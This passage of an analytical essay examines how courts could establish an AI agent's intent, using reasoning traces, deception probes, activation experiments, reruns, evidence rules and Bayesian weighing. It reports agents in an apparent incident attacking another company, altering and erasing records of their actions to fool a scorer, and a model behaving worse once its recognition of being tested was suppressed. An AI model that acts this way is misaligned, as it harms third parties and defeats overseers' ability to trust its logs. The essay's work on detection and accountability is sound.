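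A court should therefore ask whether the developer trained the model on the content of its reasoning traces. OpenAI tries not to, and METR suggests that this may be why the Hugging Face agents planned to alter the record of their actions but showed no sign of trying to disguise their reasoning. If a developer has rewarded innocent-looking reasoning, such reasoning proves very little. An admission is still strong evidence, especially if the agent then does what it wrote. Even in an honest record, the lack of an admission is only weak evidence of innocence.

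### Looking inside the model

An expert may be able to check what a model wrote against its activations, the numbers that pass between its internal layers as it works. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained a simple detector to tell honest from deceptive answers using the activations of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They tested it on new situations, such as one where the model hid insider trading. When set to flag 1% of ordinary chat answers, the detector caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers.

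A lawyer who called that 99% accuracy would be relying on the wrong comparison, which is ordinary chat. A defendant's expert would ask how often the detector flags honest answers about insider trading, because it may be responding to the subject rather than to deception. The researchers thought the method was promising but not yet good enough for a robust defence against deception.

Experts can also change the activations and observe how the model's behaviour changes, which is more convincing than only reading them. In its *System Card: Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), Anthropic describes suppressing internal patterns associated with recognising a test. In some cases, the model then behaved worse. This is evidence that recognising the test had been partly responsible for its good behaviour, although suppressing a pattern may also have other effects on the model.

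Courts have already considered brain scans, the human counterpart of readings of a model's internal activations. In *United States v. Semrau* (2012), a psychologist accused of defrauding government health programmes offered a scan to show that he had believed his bills were honest. A federal appeals court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude it, because the method's error rate outside the laboratory was unknown and the expert could not say whether Semrau had been truthful on any particular question. Activation readings can overcome the first objection more easily, because researchers can test a model thousands of times in realistic conditions. Researchers would still have to link the reading to the specific decision in dispute.

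METR had no activations from the main model in the Hugging Face attack, so its conclusions rest on what the agents did and wrote.

### Running the event again

Investigators rerun an event by recreating the situation just before the agent acted and changing one condition, as in the pricing experiments and the behavioural test of intent.

For the Hugging Face attack, the obvious change would be to tell the agents truthfully that the scorer would not read their transcripts. Handing in their strings and stopping would confirm METR's account of their motive, while attacking anyway would show that they had a different one. Investigators could also give the agents only solvable tasks, or remove the message board to find out how many would have attacked without contact with the others.

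METR could not do any of this with the main model, which OpenAI says it "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" from research access after the incident. Several LessWrong commenters considered this a serious gap. METR could query GPT-5.6 Sol, but that would reveal little about the main model, which was behind about 95% of the agents. Restricting access to a model that has just attacked another company is a sensible precaution. OpenAI also preserved the best evidence available by encrypting the model instead of deleting it, so a court may still be able to order a supervised rerun.

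A rerun also has difficulties. Hugging Face has rebuilt part of its system, and investigators would have to simulate the rest, along with hundreds of other agents. The model may notice that it is in a simulation and behave better. As with the tests on GPT-4, investigators should run both the original and the altered situation many times and compare how often the attack occurs in each. If the attack no longer occurs in the original situation, the reconstruction has probably failed and the altered version cannot prove anything.

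### Getting the evidence into court

In American federal courts, an expert who testifies about activations or reruns must satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The side calling the expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. The rule also applies to experts who rely on AI. If a METR researcher testified that 97 of 100 agents wanted information about the scorer, the judge would ask how reliable GPT-5.6 Sol's classifications were. METR could strengthen the testimony by having people label a random sample without seeing the model's answers and reporting how often their labels matched the model's.

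Rule 702 may not apply if no expert testifies, for example if a clerk prints out the same classifications and hands them to the jury. Proposed Rule 707 would have applied Rule 702's reliability standards to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert. The public comment period ran from August 2025 to February 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

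The comments were mixed. Many thought that "machine-generated" covered too much, and some saw no problem to solve yet. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes how the committee of judges and lawyers that drafts these rules then narrowed the rule to artificial intelligence and required notice to the other side. A party would ordinarily need an expert after all, with exceptions for evidence such as convincing validation tests. Under a note to the new draft, judges should consider what records a system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce its output. But in May 2026 the committee decided not to send the draft out for comment, and in June the committee above it also took no action.

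Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) says any version of the rule is more than three years away at the earliest. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* notes that the committee scheduled a symposium for October to discuss whether it needs the rule at all. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving towards shelving the project.

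Another solution, which Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) attributes to the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, is to extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI. The hearsay rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what another person told them, and Bellin would use its existing exceptions to decide which AI statements courts admit. One exception admits statements of the speaker's current intention or plan, and it would suit reasoning traces well. Furman's committee thinks the hearsay rule is a poor fit because nobody can cross-examine an AI process, but the same is true of people who have died, and this exception already admits their diaries.

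A trace that shows an agent planning its attack is part of the event, unlike an AI analyst's opinion about the attack, so the party offering it mainly has to show that it is genuine. The threshold is low, requiring only enough evidence for a jury to find that the item is what that party says it is. This is a problem when agents have altered their own transcripts, because a log can be the genuine file from OpenAI's computers and still record a command that never ran. The committee is also holding in reserve a draft rule on deepfakes. Once the other side has produced evidence that AI fabricated an item, the rule would require the party offering it to prove that it is more likely than not authentic. The drafters had fake videos in mind, but their wording seems broad enough to cover a log that an agent has forged.

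### When the logs are gone

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) applies when a party should have kept electronic records for a current or expected lawsuit but lost them because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them, and the records cannot be restored or replaced. A judge who finds that the loss harmed the other side can order whatever is needed to repair the harm. The judge can tell jurors to presume that the records were unfavourable, or decide the case against the party that lost them, only after finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence.

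The penalty for losing evidence of intent therefore depends on whether the party that lost it intended to deprive the other side of it. Most of METR's transcripts were missing small pieces, often because the agents' computing environments had reset. A routine loss like that would not break the rule if it happened before anyone expected a lawsuit. If an agent erased its own log to fool a scorer, the company would not have intended to deprive anyone of evidence, so the claimant could lose both the evidence and the presumption that would have replaced it.

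The duty to take reasonable steps to preserve evidence partly protects claimants when AI agents edit their own records. After METR's report, a developer facing a lawsuit knows that agents may try to do this. If the developer keeps the only copy of the records where its agents can edit it, a judge could reasonably find that the developer failed to protect the evidence, and could let jurors hear about the loss.

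### Adding the evidence together

Several weak pieces of evidence can make a strong case, but only if they are independent. Suppose investigators want to know whether an agent that entered a stranger's computer knew that the computer was real or took it for part of a test. Before looking at the record, they put the odds that it knew at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. They then find three things:

- The agent's reasoning trace says the computer is real.
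- The agent told another agent the same thing.
- An AI analyst classified the break-in as deliberate.

Each finding has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable it is if the agent knew than if it did not. Suppose agents that know write so in their traces 25% of the time, and agents that do not know write it by mistake 5% of the time. The ratio for the trace is then 25 ÷ 5 = 5. Say the ratio is 3 for the message and 2 for the classification. If the three are independent, the investigators multiply:

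odds = 1/4 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 7.5, so probability = 7.5 ÷ 8.5 ≈ 88%

Now suppose the agent copied the message from its trace, and the analyst read nothing but the trace. The last two findings only repeat the first:

odds = 1/4 × 5 = 1.25, so probability = 1.25 ÷ 2.25 ≈ 56%

Both figures exceed 50%, so either would meet the ordinary civil standard. The law does not set percentages for the higher standards, but in a 1982 survey by the law professor C. M. A. McCauliff, American judges on average put clear and convincing evidence at about 75% and proof beyond reasonable doubt at about 90%. By those averages, 88% would be enough for punitive damages in a case like the one against Tesla but not quite enough for a criminal conviction, and 56% would not be enough for either.

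Evidence about AI agents is especially likely to contain such repeats. A thousand transcripts can come from one model, and the analyst reading them may be a copy of that model. Investigators who have reached a probability of 56% would learn more from one independent test than from hundreds of similar traces. If a well-designed rerun had a likelihood ratio of 10, it would raise the odds from 1.25 to 12.5 and the probability to about 93%.

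These numbers are useful for planning an investigation, but lawyers should be wary of giving them to a jury. In *R v Adams* (1996), an English rape case that depended on DNA evidence, the defence taught the jurors to combine the evidence using this kind of formula. The Court of Appeal disapproved, reasoning that jurors should weigh evidence with common sense and might disagree about every number they put into the formula.
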